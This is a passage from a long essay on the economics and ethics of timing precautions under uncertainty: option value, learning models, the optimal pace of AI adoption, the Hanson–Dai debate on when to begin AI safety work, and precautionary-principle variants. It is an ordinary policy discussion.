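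*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) brought this reasoning into environmental economics. Suppose farmers want to clear a forest, and nobody yet knows how valuable its plants and animals are. If the farmers leave the forest alone, they can still clear it later, but they can't undo the clearing. Counting only average costs and benefits therefore makes clearing look better than it is, even to someone who is not averse to risk.

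This gives people a reason for restraint even without a threat model. They only need to think that bad news is possible, that it may arrive in time to matter, and that the step would be hard to reverse.

Remedies can be irreversible too. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that nobody can recover money sunk into cutting emissions or reverse the warming that builds up while governments wait. Ordinary people seem to care about irreversible spending. The chapter describes a survey in which researchers asked 158 people about paying for cleaner water in Iowa's Clear Lake now or waiting a year to learn more. The cost that respondents attached to committing early was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay.

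Few studies have estimated option value, and it is not always large. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but that counting the forests' benefits to the rest of the world made a much larger difference.

The advice to "keep your options open" is incomplete. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility comes in degrees, and that a delay can gradually reduce the benefits of acting or remove the chance to act altogether. Decision-makers still have to compare the mistake of acting with the mistake of waiting, including which would be harder to undo.

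### Whether to act first or learn first

Clearing a forest or building a dam is close to an all-or-nothing choice. With asbestos or greenhouse gases, the danger grows with exposure, and people choose each year how much to limit it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether people making this kind of yearly choice should take more precautions now if they expect to know more later.

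Their model has two periods. In the first, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. Part of what they consume stays in the environment and adds to the harm in the second period, so prevention in the first period means consuming less. Between the periods, scientists report on how toxic the good is, and people then decide how much more to consume. The economists compare this society with one that faces the same risk but expects less informative reports, or none.

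Under a "learn then act" strategy, people carry on for now and adjust once the report comes. Better information will help them avoid needless sacrifices, so they expect to be better off later and feel less need to hold back today. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect. Under the opposite strategy, "act then learn", cautious people consume less now because of the precautionary effect. They will respond strongly to the report's findings, which makes their future exposure harder to predict than it would be without a report, and they cut back to prepare for that uncertainty.

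Which effect is stronger depends on two features of people's preferences. Let *v* be the function that gives the satisfaction, or utility, they get from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a risk to their future income makes them save. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information leads to earlier prevention only if

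*P* ≥ 2*A*,

that is, only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. This condition is sufficient when the risk is small, when the harm has just two possible levels, or when the utility function belongs to a standard family. Outside those cases, the direction depends on the particular risk and the particular information.

If people view a given percentage gain or loss the same way however rich they are, economists can describe their attitude to risk with a single number, called relative risk aversion. The condition holds if that number is 1 or less. A person whose number is exactly 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth, and in the model the prospect of learning does not affect their early consumption. Someone who would refuse the toss has a number above 1, and should take fewer precautions now if they expect to learn more. Published estimates of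 relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

This result means that the prospect of learning more is a reason for a sufficiently prudent society to start prevention sooner, but can justify weaker immediate measures in a society with fairly ordinary attitudes to risk. It therefore challenges both people who would wait, who often treat future knowledge as an obvious reason to postpone prevention, and people who favour precaution, who sometimes argue that scientific uncertainty justifies stronger measures straight away.

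Irreversibility shifts the balance towards early action. In the model, the toxic stock is irreversible if nobody can remove it faster than it decays. In one simulation, with relative risk aversion at 0.5, better information reduced early consumption from 10 to 4 when the stock was reversible, and to less than 2 when it was irreversible. With relative risk aversion at 2, better information raised early consumption when the stock was reversible, and could raise or lower it when the stock was irreversible. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, found that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

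The model compares how much a society should do to prevent a catastrophe when it expects to learn more about the risk and when it doesn't. A society that should do less because it expects to learn more may still need to do a great deal. In the model, the information also arrives on schedule without any effort, so the result is no reason to postpone the research that produces it. Everyone also survives into the second period, but if the catastrophe could happen before the information arrives, waiting for the information would have less benefit.

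### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

What can be done about such a risk depends largely on whether time alone brings knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it does. In their model, a new technology such as AI may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, however widely people use the technology. Even a planner who is neutral about risk should therefore adopt it gradually, speeding up as confidence grows. When a disaster would be severe, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's power.

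Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology can be used for two periods. Each period of use brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage of 4. Without learning, it is worth using only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. But if one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful and people can then stop, it is worth trying at any chance up to 40%, ignoring discounting.

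This is a serious argument against early restrictions, and it works best for harms that people can survive and correct. Gans is mainly concerned with problems like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. In his model, there is again a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible. With a catastrophic risk, the first clear evidence from using the technology might be the catastrophe itself, so people would have to learn from small trials, laboratory tests or less dangerous versions.

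*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a cap on how far a technology may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Going slowly preserves the chance to stop if the news is bad and gives people time to develop countermeasures. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what a company has learned privately or how much it stands to gain. To set the cap, the regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger, and in the case of AI, people disagree about that number most.

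### Preparing without ranking the threats

Governments usually prepare by ranking threats by likelihood and impact, which works poorly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. The UK's national security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and events expected less than once in 100,000 years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from the capabilities a government would need in many possible crises, without deciding which crisis is most likely. Defence and disaster planners already work this way.

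The method begins with scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, the planners pick three yes-or-no features for each group, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. They then list abilities a government might need, such as shutting down a deployed AI system or coordinating with other countries. For each scenario, they ask whether each ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might do to others.

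Finally, a government chooses a rule for setting priorities. The rule might favour measures that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, or measures that are indispensable in the worst ones. In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that holds up, governments could start with these two measures without agreeing on how likely each threat is. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed AI systems.

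These results are tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, did the rating themselves, and gave each one at most two ratings. They present the rankings mainly to illustrate the method.

A sceptic can object that it is wasteful to build capacity without a specific threat in mind, and some of the pilot's findings support this. In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the response needed up to 12 of the 13 abilities at once. A government that had built nine of them might be no better able to stop the crisis than one that had built none. Building the full list would also cost far more than any government could spend, and the method gives no guidance on when to pay for the expensive items. The method also still depends partly on guesses about likelihood, because larger groups of scenarios have more influence on the result. US emergency planners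 once drew up a list of needed abilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism.

Preparing for a specific threat can be wasteful too. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. This objection applies most to specialised equipment and teams, which may be useless if the danger takes another form. It applies much less to cheap arrangements that most emergencies would require. Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little, and a government can take them before it knows which crisis, if any, is coming.

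## Whether it is better to wait until the problem takes shape

Modest preparation for a danger that nobody can yet describe is easier to justify than spending large sums, or many researchers' careers, on it. The best argument for holding back is that people will understand the danger better later and still have time to deal with it. Robin Hanson has defended this argument about AI since the 2000s.

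### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson gives his reasons at length in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that studies the future of AI. He agrees that AI will eventually be a large part of the world and deserve a good deal of effort, but he objects to doing the work before anyone knows how the systems will be built, who will sell them or how people will use them.

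In his view, people mostly learn to control a technology by studying particular designs. Engineers designing a nuclear plant prepare for accidents that may never happen by going through the plans, asking what would follow if this pipe burst or that strut broke, and changing the design. They need the plans to do this, and someone who has only the abstract idea of a machine smarter than people has no plans to examine.

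Waiting also leaves more money to spend once people know how to use it. At a return of 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $4.30 in thirty years. If researchers' pay rises by 2% a year over the same period, that $4.30 buys only about 2.4 times as much work as a dollar buys today.

Hanson also expects people to notice problems while they are still small. Cars crash often, but each crash hurts few people, and engineers can study the wrecks. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but governments already know that generals can stop obeying, and Hanson thinks the usual protections against coups are good enough. He would rely on liability insurance for harm to bystanders,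 but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurer itself.

Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, to show how odd very early work can look. They could hardly have understood the problems, and a field of nuclear war studies would have had nothing to study for more than nine centuries. His rule is that people should start building a field only when the time left until they need it is roughly the time it takes to build.

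His last worry is that early alarms make people stop listening. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, and most people have learned to ignore them. People might also start ignoring warnings about AI just when the danger becomes real. He worries less about the experts than about their followers, because a hundred experts can word a warning carefully but can't control a hundred thousand fans.

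Hanson does make a useful distinction. An engineer who says that a pipe is about to break loses credibility if it holds, but one who says only that it could break does not. So early warnings damage credibility mainly when they are overconfident, and people can give them without claiming to know the date. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019) that nearly everything he reads on AI safety is careful in this way. He admits, though, that many people who work on the subject full time privately expect human-level AI within a decade or two, or at least within their lifetimes.

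Hanson still wants a few people, perhaps a dozen or a hundred, to keep asking whether it is time to work on AI risk. He also suggests a system for tracking progress, so that they can tell everyone else when to start.

### What passenger jets needed first

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in May 2024. He compared urgently seeking ways to control AI much smarter than people to demanding, in 1925, ways to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed, and engineers later did so through decades of gradual improvement.

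The usual reply is that many of those improvements followed crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split, showing that the cabin wore out after far fewer flights than its designers had expected. Engineers could apply the lesson because the deaths were limited to dozens of people. Hanson accepts that some problems may arrive too suddenly or on too large a scale to learn from, but he thinks they are rare.

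The history of aviation also gives some support to early work. In 1926 a US law provided for licensing pilots, inspecting aircraft and investigating accidents. The first jet flew thirteen years later. The officials who set up that system knew nothing about turbojets, but their successors could use it for jets. LeCun is right that nobody could have worked on the fatigue of jet cabins in 1925, but people could still build institutions that would find such a fault once it appeared.

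Both comparisons also depend on how far away the technology is. Nuclear weapons came more than nine centuries after the year 1000, while the first jet flight came only fourteen years after 1925. Someone who finds the first comparison convincing has already assumed a long wait.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Hanson expects a long wait and plenty of warning because progress usually comes in small steps. For years the main argument against him was Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can react. Hanson concedes that if this will happen, people must do the safety work beforehand and, because nobody knows the date, start now. He thinks the scenario is possible, but much less likely than Yudkowsky does.

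Whether it is safe to wait depends on what Hanson calls "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year, or about 14% over the next thirty years. Now suppose it takes 100 advances, one after another, each needing two years on average. The average total is still 200 years, but quick and slow advances tend to cancel out, so the total has about a two in three chance of falling within 20 years of that. There is almost no chance of completing all 100 within thirty years. People could therefore safely wait several decades if AI requires many small advances, but waiting would be a gamble if it depends on a single breakthrough.

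Hanson cites the history of innovation as evidence that steps are usually small. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards. In every academic field, the few most cited papers receive only a small share of citations. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was on trend for the computing power it used, though it was ahead of the trend over time. When one narrow field does advance suddenly, the effect on technology as a whole is usually modest.

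Byrnes answers that the spread of citations shows only that many people are working on different things, and that this does not rule out a sudden advance. The Poincaré conjecture went without a proof for about a century, and nobody knew how close a proof was until Grigori Perelman announced his in 2002.

A more general difficulty is that small steps can be fast. If each of the 100 advances in the earlier example made research slightly more productive, so that the next took 5% less time, the total would fall from 200 years to about 40, even though no single step would be a jump. Hanson argues that if people are only halfway after many years of work, they are very unlikely to finish in the next five. In this example, they would be halfway after 37 years and complete the remaining 50 advances in less than three. The numbers are invented, but they show that gradual progress gives a long warning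 only if its pace stays roughly steady.

People disagree about whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to matter in this way. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, probably because new ideas are getting harder to find. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined data from the AI company Anthropic and confirmed that progress had accelerated in late 2025. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because some of the data are private and the measure of progress is Anthropic's own. The two findings are compatible, because AI can make researchers faster while the problems they face get harder. The steps shorten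 only if AI speeds up researchers more than the harder problems slow them down.

Others who expect gradual change attach a similar condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan defends treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he says self-improving AI could cause. He also argues that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because adopting a technology widely takes much longer than inventing it.

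### Which work gains from an early start

Early effort does not have to be detailed technical research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. He finds that one favours delay and the other four favour an early start.

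Nearsightedness is the effect that favours delay. A distant danger is hard to see clearly, so someone who spends ten years on it now may be working on the wrong risk, or on the wrong part of the right one. Other researchers might have solved the problem anyway, or better tools might have made it easy. This is Hanson's point about concrete designs, applied to how people might waste their careers.

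Course setting favours starting early, because a group training for the wrong task loses less by finding out in the first year than in the tenth. Self-improvement does too, because someone who learns a skill at twenty can use it for longer than someone who learns it at fifty. So does growth, which means using present work to make more work possible later, through investment or recruitment. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Serial depth also favours an early start, because some tasks have to be done in order. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord is least sure about serial depth, and the examples he knew of from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

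He roughly estimates that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now as later. He makes exceptions for early technical research that helps show whether a risk is credible, or that persuades other academics to take the subject seriously.

Ord and Hanson would therefore both have put off most detailed research. They disagree about recruitment. Ord counts it among the best early uses of time, while Hanson thinks it attracts excitable fans. Ord recognises some of the danger, noting that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. Neither measures how much harm early recruitment does, so this part of the dispute rests on judgment.

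Ord also proposed a timetable, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended a decade of general preparation, ending in 2024, followed by a shift towards research on specific risks.

### Reasons for urgency without a sudden jump

Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a blog post drafted in 2017, is a direct answer to Hanson's claim that foom was still the main reason for concern. Dai, a computer engineer, gives four reasons that do not need a single AI to race ahead:

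- People's property rights may not hold against AIs that are far more capable than people, even if many such AIs exist.
- Systems that reliably share human values will probably cost more to design and run. If the first human-level AIs are not of this kind, safer ones may never catch up.
- AIs' share of the economy could grow slowly by their standards and very quickly by ours.
- By the time everyone can see that the problem is hard, AIs able to manipulate people's beliefs may be close.

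The point about cost is the biggest problem for someone who plans to wait. It implies that researchers could find a remedy after a clear warning and still be too late, because companies would already depend on cheaper systems that lack the remedy.

Byrnes describes how this might look from year to year. AI systems become gradually more powerful over a decade or two, and each year brings worse accidents. People propose remedies, but some fail and others make the systems less useful. Some countries regulate, while others hope that a more capable AI will fix the problem. Warnings are plentiful in this scenario, but engineers who can reproduce a fault do not necessarily know how to correct it. If dangerous AI takes *N* years to develop and making it safe takes *N* + 5, people can see the danger coming and still not be ready.

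He also thinks that people are already missing chances to make important choices. Today's research affects which kind of AI people eventually build, and some kinds may be much harder to control than others. Abandoning a line of research is fairly easy while it is decades from success, but persuading the whole world not to run a working program that anyone could download would be nearly impossible.

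In the discussion under Dai's post, Hanson argues that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they spend. If so, a large effort after the warning can replace a small one before it. Several readers disagreed. One guessed that a software team's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a job that takes ten programmers twenty years would take ten billion programmers to finish in two. The formula is too crude to take literally, but most managers have seen extra staff fail to rescue a late project. The reader added that the formula would not apply if the problem needed one breakthrough and many small teams could look for it separately, because doubling the number of teams might then roughly double the chance of success.

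AI has since strengthened Hanson's position for some kinds of research. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. If AI can do safety research at that speed, a late start matters less. But people would then be relying on AI to make AI safe, and would need a way to check its work. Faster research would also do little to speed up the parts of a response that depend on people reaching agreement.

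Dai also doubts the argument about savings, because leaving AI safety research undone today does not produce twice as many researchers in thirty years. Donors can save their money, but once the warnings are clear, many others will give too, and people who can do the work will be in short supply. Another reader concluded from this that if a sudden jump and a gradual rise are equally likely, and a gradual rise would attract ten times as much funding later, early donors should concentrate on the sudden jump, because nobody else will have time to help.

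Hanson was not persuaded. He pointed out that people in every research area ask for more money for it, so outsiders need stronger evidence than researchers' own enthusiasm. Dai conceded not knowing of any really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades. But Dai's main reason for starting early was that the safest approaches seemed to depend on hard philosophical problems that might take a century to solve, so ten years' warning would be far too short. Hanson doubted that philosophy would be much use, and expected better results from studying real systems once they existed.

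### Whether people would recognise the warning

A plan to wait for a sign works only if people agree that they have seen it. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will be such a sign for human-level AI, and that people will still be disagreeing about how near the danger is when it arrives. He points out that people often stay in a room that is filling with smoke if nobody else gets up. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows what it means, and nobody looks foolish for leaving.

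Yudkowsky adds that even the people doing the work often fail to see that a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. At a conference where leading AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

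More recent cases fit this pattern. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as alien tools that were shaking up his profession. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee who had published forecasts of AI's software skills in mid-January 2026 found them "much too conservative" a month later. These cases drew attention because they were striking, so they do not show how often experts err in this direction. Experts have also announced breakthroughs that did not come. But a plan to wait for a sign fails if the experts miss it on the one occasion that matters.

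Hanson in effect proposes building the missing alarm. He suggests asking experienced researchers which problems AI still cannot handle, and tracking how automated each of about 800 kinds of American job has become. When he described the job data, they had changed little in twenty years. They would also give a late warning, since a job becomes automated only after someone has built the technology and employers have adopted it. Tests of what new systems can do give earlier warning, but people must still decide how much to do about the results.

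### Comparing warning time with lead time

In a comment on Dai's post, Hanson writes that even if things change fast, waiting makes sense as long as there is enough warning and people can move resources to the problem quickly enough. Dai also thinks that deciding when to start means judging which sign would leave enough time. So the two sides accept nearly the same condition, that waiting works only if the warning time is longer than the time needed to prepare.

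Yudkowsky's argument adds a term. Between the first recognised sign and the decision to act, people may spend months or years arguing about what the sign means. If *D* is the time spent arguing, and *W* and *L* are again the warning time and the lead time, people who wait will be ready only if

*W* > *D* + *L*.

If a company runs an AI model on its own computers and discovers that it is helping people make weapons, the company can withdraw it within hours. Even if managers argue for a week, a month's warning is plenty, so nobody has to decide years beforehand which models to withdraw. This does not work for a model that anyone can download, because it is very hard to take back.

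Arms control treaties are slow. At the United Nations in 1958, Ireland proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force twelve years later, in 1970. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson himself expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. If governments recognised the transition on its first day and agreed at once to negotiate, a treaty that took twelve years would still arrive about two years after the transition ended.

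Nobody knows how much warning there will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from zero to twenty years. A treaty that takes twelve years has a 40% chance of being ready in time, even if work on it starts as soon as the warning comes. If diplomats have already done half the work, the chance rises to 70%. Early work can therefore help even if it is unfinished, and it helps most on the measures that take longest.

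Hanson's advice therefore suits responses that people can put together quickly once they see a problem. It is much weaker for a treaty, a new regulator or research with many stages, unless the danger is so far off that even these can wait.

### How the forecasts have fared

In 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several. Researchers usually said forty or fifty years, but he distrusted their answers because they depended on how the question was asked. In one survey, researchers expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the last twenty years, and to project that pace forward.

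AI progress has sped up. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public AI models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The length of task is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so they do not measure everything people can do, and AI has not reached human level in every kind of work. But a wait of a century for human-level AI now looks very unlikely.

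Some forecasts that once seemed extreme have held up better. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Neither period has ended, and Christiano may be wrong, but few people who follow AI would now call his numbers crazy.

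Ord still expects a fairly long wait, though a much shorter one than Hanson did. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he says that AI able to transform the world is probably a decade away and that people should plan for a broad range of dates. He considers it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

Hanson has not changed his mind much. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he writes that recent events have taught people little about the social effects of future AI. He argues that most complaints about AI are really about changes that the future would bring anyway, and that AI may only bring them sooner. He may be right about many of them. But for anyone deciding when to prepare, the earlier arrival of these changes is most of the difficulty, because it shortens the warning without making treaties quicker to negotiate.

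LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on the belief that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks this will take a different system that learns how the physical world works. If he is right, the design that matters most does not exist yet, and his comparison with the turbojet is still partly valid. It applies less well to the dangers of today's models, which researchers can already examine and test.

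Hanson's forecast was wrong, but that does not refute his advice to wait until the systems are concrete and the time left is close to the time a response would take. Nothing since 2019 has shown this rule to be wrong, and he seems right that concrete designs matter, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on language models that nobody could have run twenty years ago. But someone who accepted everything Hanson said except the date would now start work on the responses that take a long time. His claim that serious problems will first appear in a small and correctable form remains untested, because it is about a catastrophe that has not happened.

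The argument about savings also depended on the date. A donor who followed Hanson's advice in 2019 and earned 5% a year would have about 40% more money by now. The fourfold gain would not come until 2049.

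## What the precautionary principle adds

Hanson advises people to wait until a danger is concrete enough to study. Health and environmental regulators have argued about similar advice for decades, partly because of substances like asbestos. Officials often disregarded early signs of harm because nobody had proved that the substances caused it, and by the time somebody had, it was too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before scientists have established a harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual summary, "better safe than sorry," and notes that people disagree widely about what rule it implies.

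### The three parts of a precautionary rule

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes them as a damage condition (which harm the rule covers), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must connect an activity with that harm) and a remedy. If the harm and the evidence both meet their conditions, people should apply the remedy.

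Three well-known versions show how much the parts can vary. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors set out the third version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014).

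| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects are not fully established | Take precautions; those who propose the activity must prove it safe |
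| Taleb and colleagues | Irreversible ruin that could spread through a whole system | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Do not go ahead; those who propose the activity must prove it safe |

The Rio version is the weakest, because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions still comply with it as long as they don't blame that uncertainty. It does count against waiting, though, because the hope of knowing more later is not a good enough reason to put off a measure that is already worth its cost.

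The Wingspread Statement creates a duty to act, even against small harms, but it leaves open who must act, who pays and how much precaution is enough. Using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden might or might not be a threat to the environment.

Taleb and colleagues propose the strictest remedy for the narrowest class of damage. They apply it only to ruin, a loss from which nobody recovers, such as human extinction. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin looks reasonable once, but people who take it 10,000 times have a 63% chance of being ruined. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. That follows only if the risk stays roughly constant each time. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and each new one were half the size of the last, the total chance of ruin would be no more than about one in 5,000, however many risks people took.

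They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But in the simple model of extinction described earlier, the future has a finite value because later centuries are dangerous too. Their argument also implies that a precaution is infinitely bad if it has any chance of leading to ruin.

Taleb and colleagues' most useful idea for an unclear danger is that people can often tell how far a harm could spread without knowing how it would start. They would allow small-scale nuclear power because an accident does local damage of a kind that experts have studied extensively. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which by 2014 already made up almost 90% of American corn, because the plants can cross with wild relatives and nobody could then remove the altered genes. They add that experiments cannot reveal everything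 a change might do to a complex system. If so, nobody can prove near-certain safety, and the rule amounts to a ban on anything new that might do harm everywhere.

### How much evidence is enough

The knowledge condition matters most when a danger is unclear, because such a danger may fail to meet it. If mere possibility were enough, people would have to avoid any activity that, for all anyone knows, could cause a catastrophe. Manson calls this the catastrophe principle. His objection to it resembles the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that God may exist and may punish unbelievers for eternity, so the prudent choice is to believe. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe.

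Precautions have the same problem. Stopping research on viruses might prevent a laboratory leak that would kill a billion people, but it might also prevent the discovery of a vaccine that would save a billion. If mere possibility is all that counts, the catastrophe principle requires people both to stop the research and to continue it.

Evidence for one of these possibilities and not the other would break the tie, so a usable rule must require some evidence. But Turner and Hartzell note that a demanding knowledge condition defeats the purpose of the principle, because people could then apply it only after resolving most of the uncertainty.

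Many defenders of the principle ask for a "real possibility," meaning some evidence for the danger, even if nobody can give it a precise probability. The evidence might be an understood mechanism, several independent findings, agreement among experts, or similar past events. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet passes this test, although nobody knows when it might happen. The idea that 5G phone networks damage people's health fails because it has no credible scientific support. Severity counts only after a danger passes the test, when a worse harm needs less evidence to justify the same precaution. If severity could help a danger pass, anyone could make an imaginary catastrophe pass by claiming it would be bad enough, as Pascal's mugger did.

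A danger can be a real possibility even if its threat model is incomplete, because no single kind of evidence is essential. AIDS would have met that standard in early 1983, when doctors could see the patients but did not know the cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, which asks for "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious. He judges plausibility partly by whether a threat resembles known cases and fits with what scientists already know.

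One of two puzzles Carter and Peterson raise about any such test, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, is whether the evidence required should depend on how bad the harm would be. If it should not, the rule can't explain why catastrophes deserve special treatment. If it should, somebody has to decide how bad the harm is, and people with different interests may disagree. An environmental regulator may see the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species as a grave loss, while a construction company sees it as a minor one. This puzzle is less serious for global catastrophes, because hardly anyone would call a billion deaths minor.

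The other puzzle concerns far-fetched risks with unreliable estimates. Suppose experts put the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at one in a billion, but that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so a less reliable estimate makes the substance look safer, which is backwards. Setting a separate cut-off for each figure has odd results too. Of two risks, only the far smaller one could count, because its estimate was very slightly less reliable.

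The backwards result comes from leaving out the case where the experts are wrong, which can account for nearly all of the risk, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion estimate. But someone has to estimate the risk if the experts are wrong, and for a poorly understood danger that estimate may be little more than a guess.

What the unreliable evidence shows also matters. Doubts about a study that found a substance safe are a reason for more caution, while doubts about the only study that found it dangerous are a reason for less. Taleb and colleagues stress the first kind, arguing that people who distrust climate models should want stricter climate policies, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely and no benefit makes up for ruin. This is a good argument once there is separate evidence that ruin could happen.

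### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) gives examples of precautions that might do harm. Banning pesticides in poor countries may spread malaria, and limiting nuclear power or genetically modified crops may leave people short of energy or food. These are real possibilities, so a stronger knowledge condition does not solve the problem. In 2005 Sunstein proposed replacing the principle with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, though he has since accepted that it has a role.

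The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies with a restricted form of "maximin," the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without restrictions, maximin can be absurd. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of paying 15. Gardiner would use it only under four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

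- People have no probabilities, or none they can trust.
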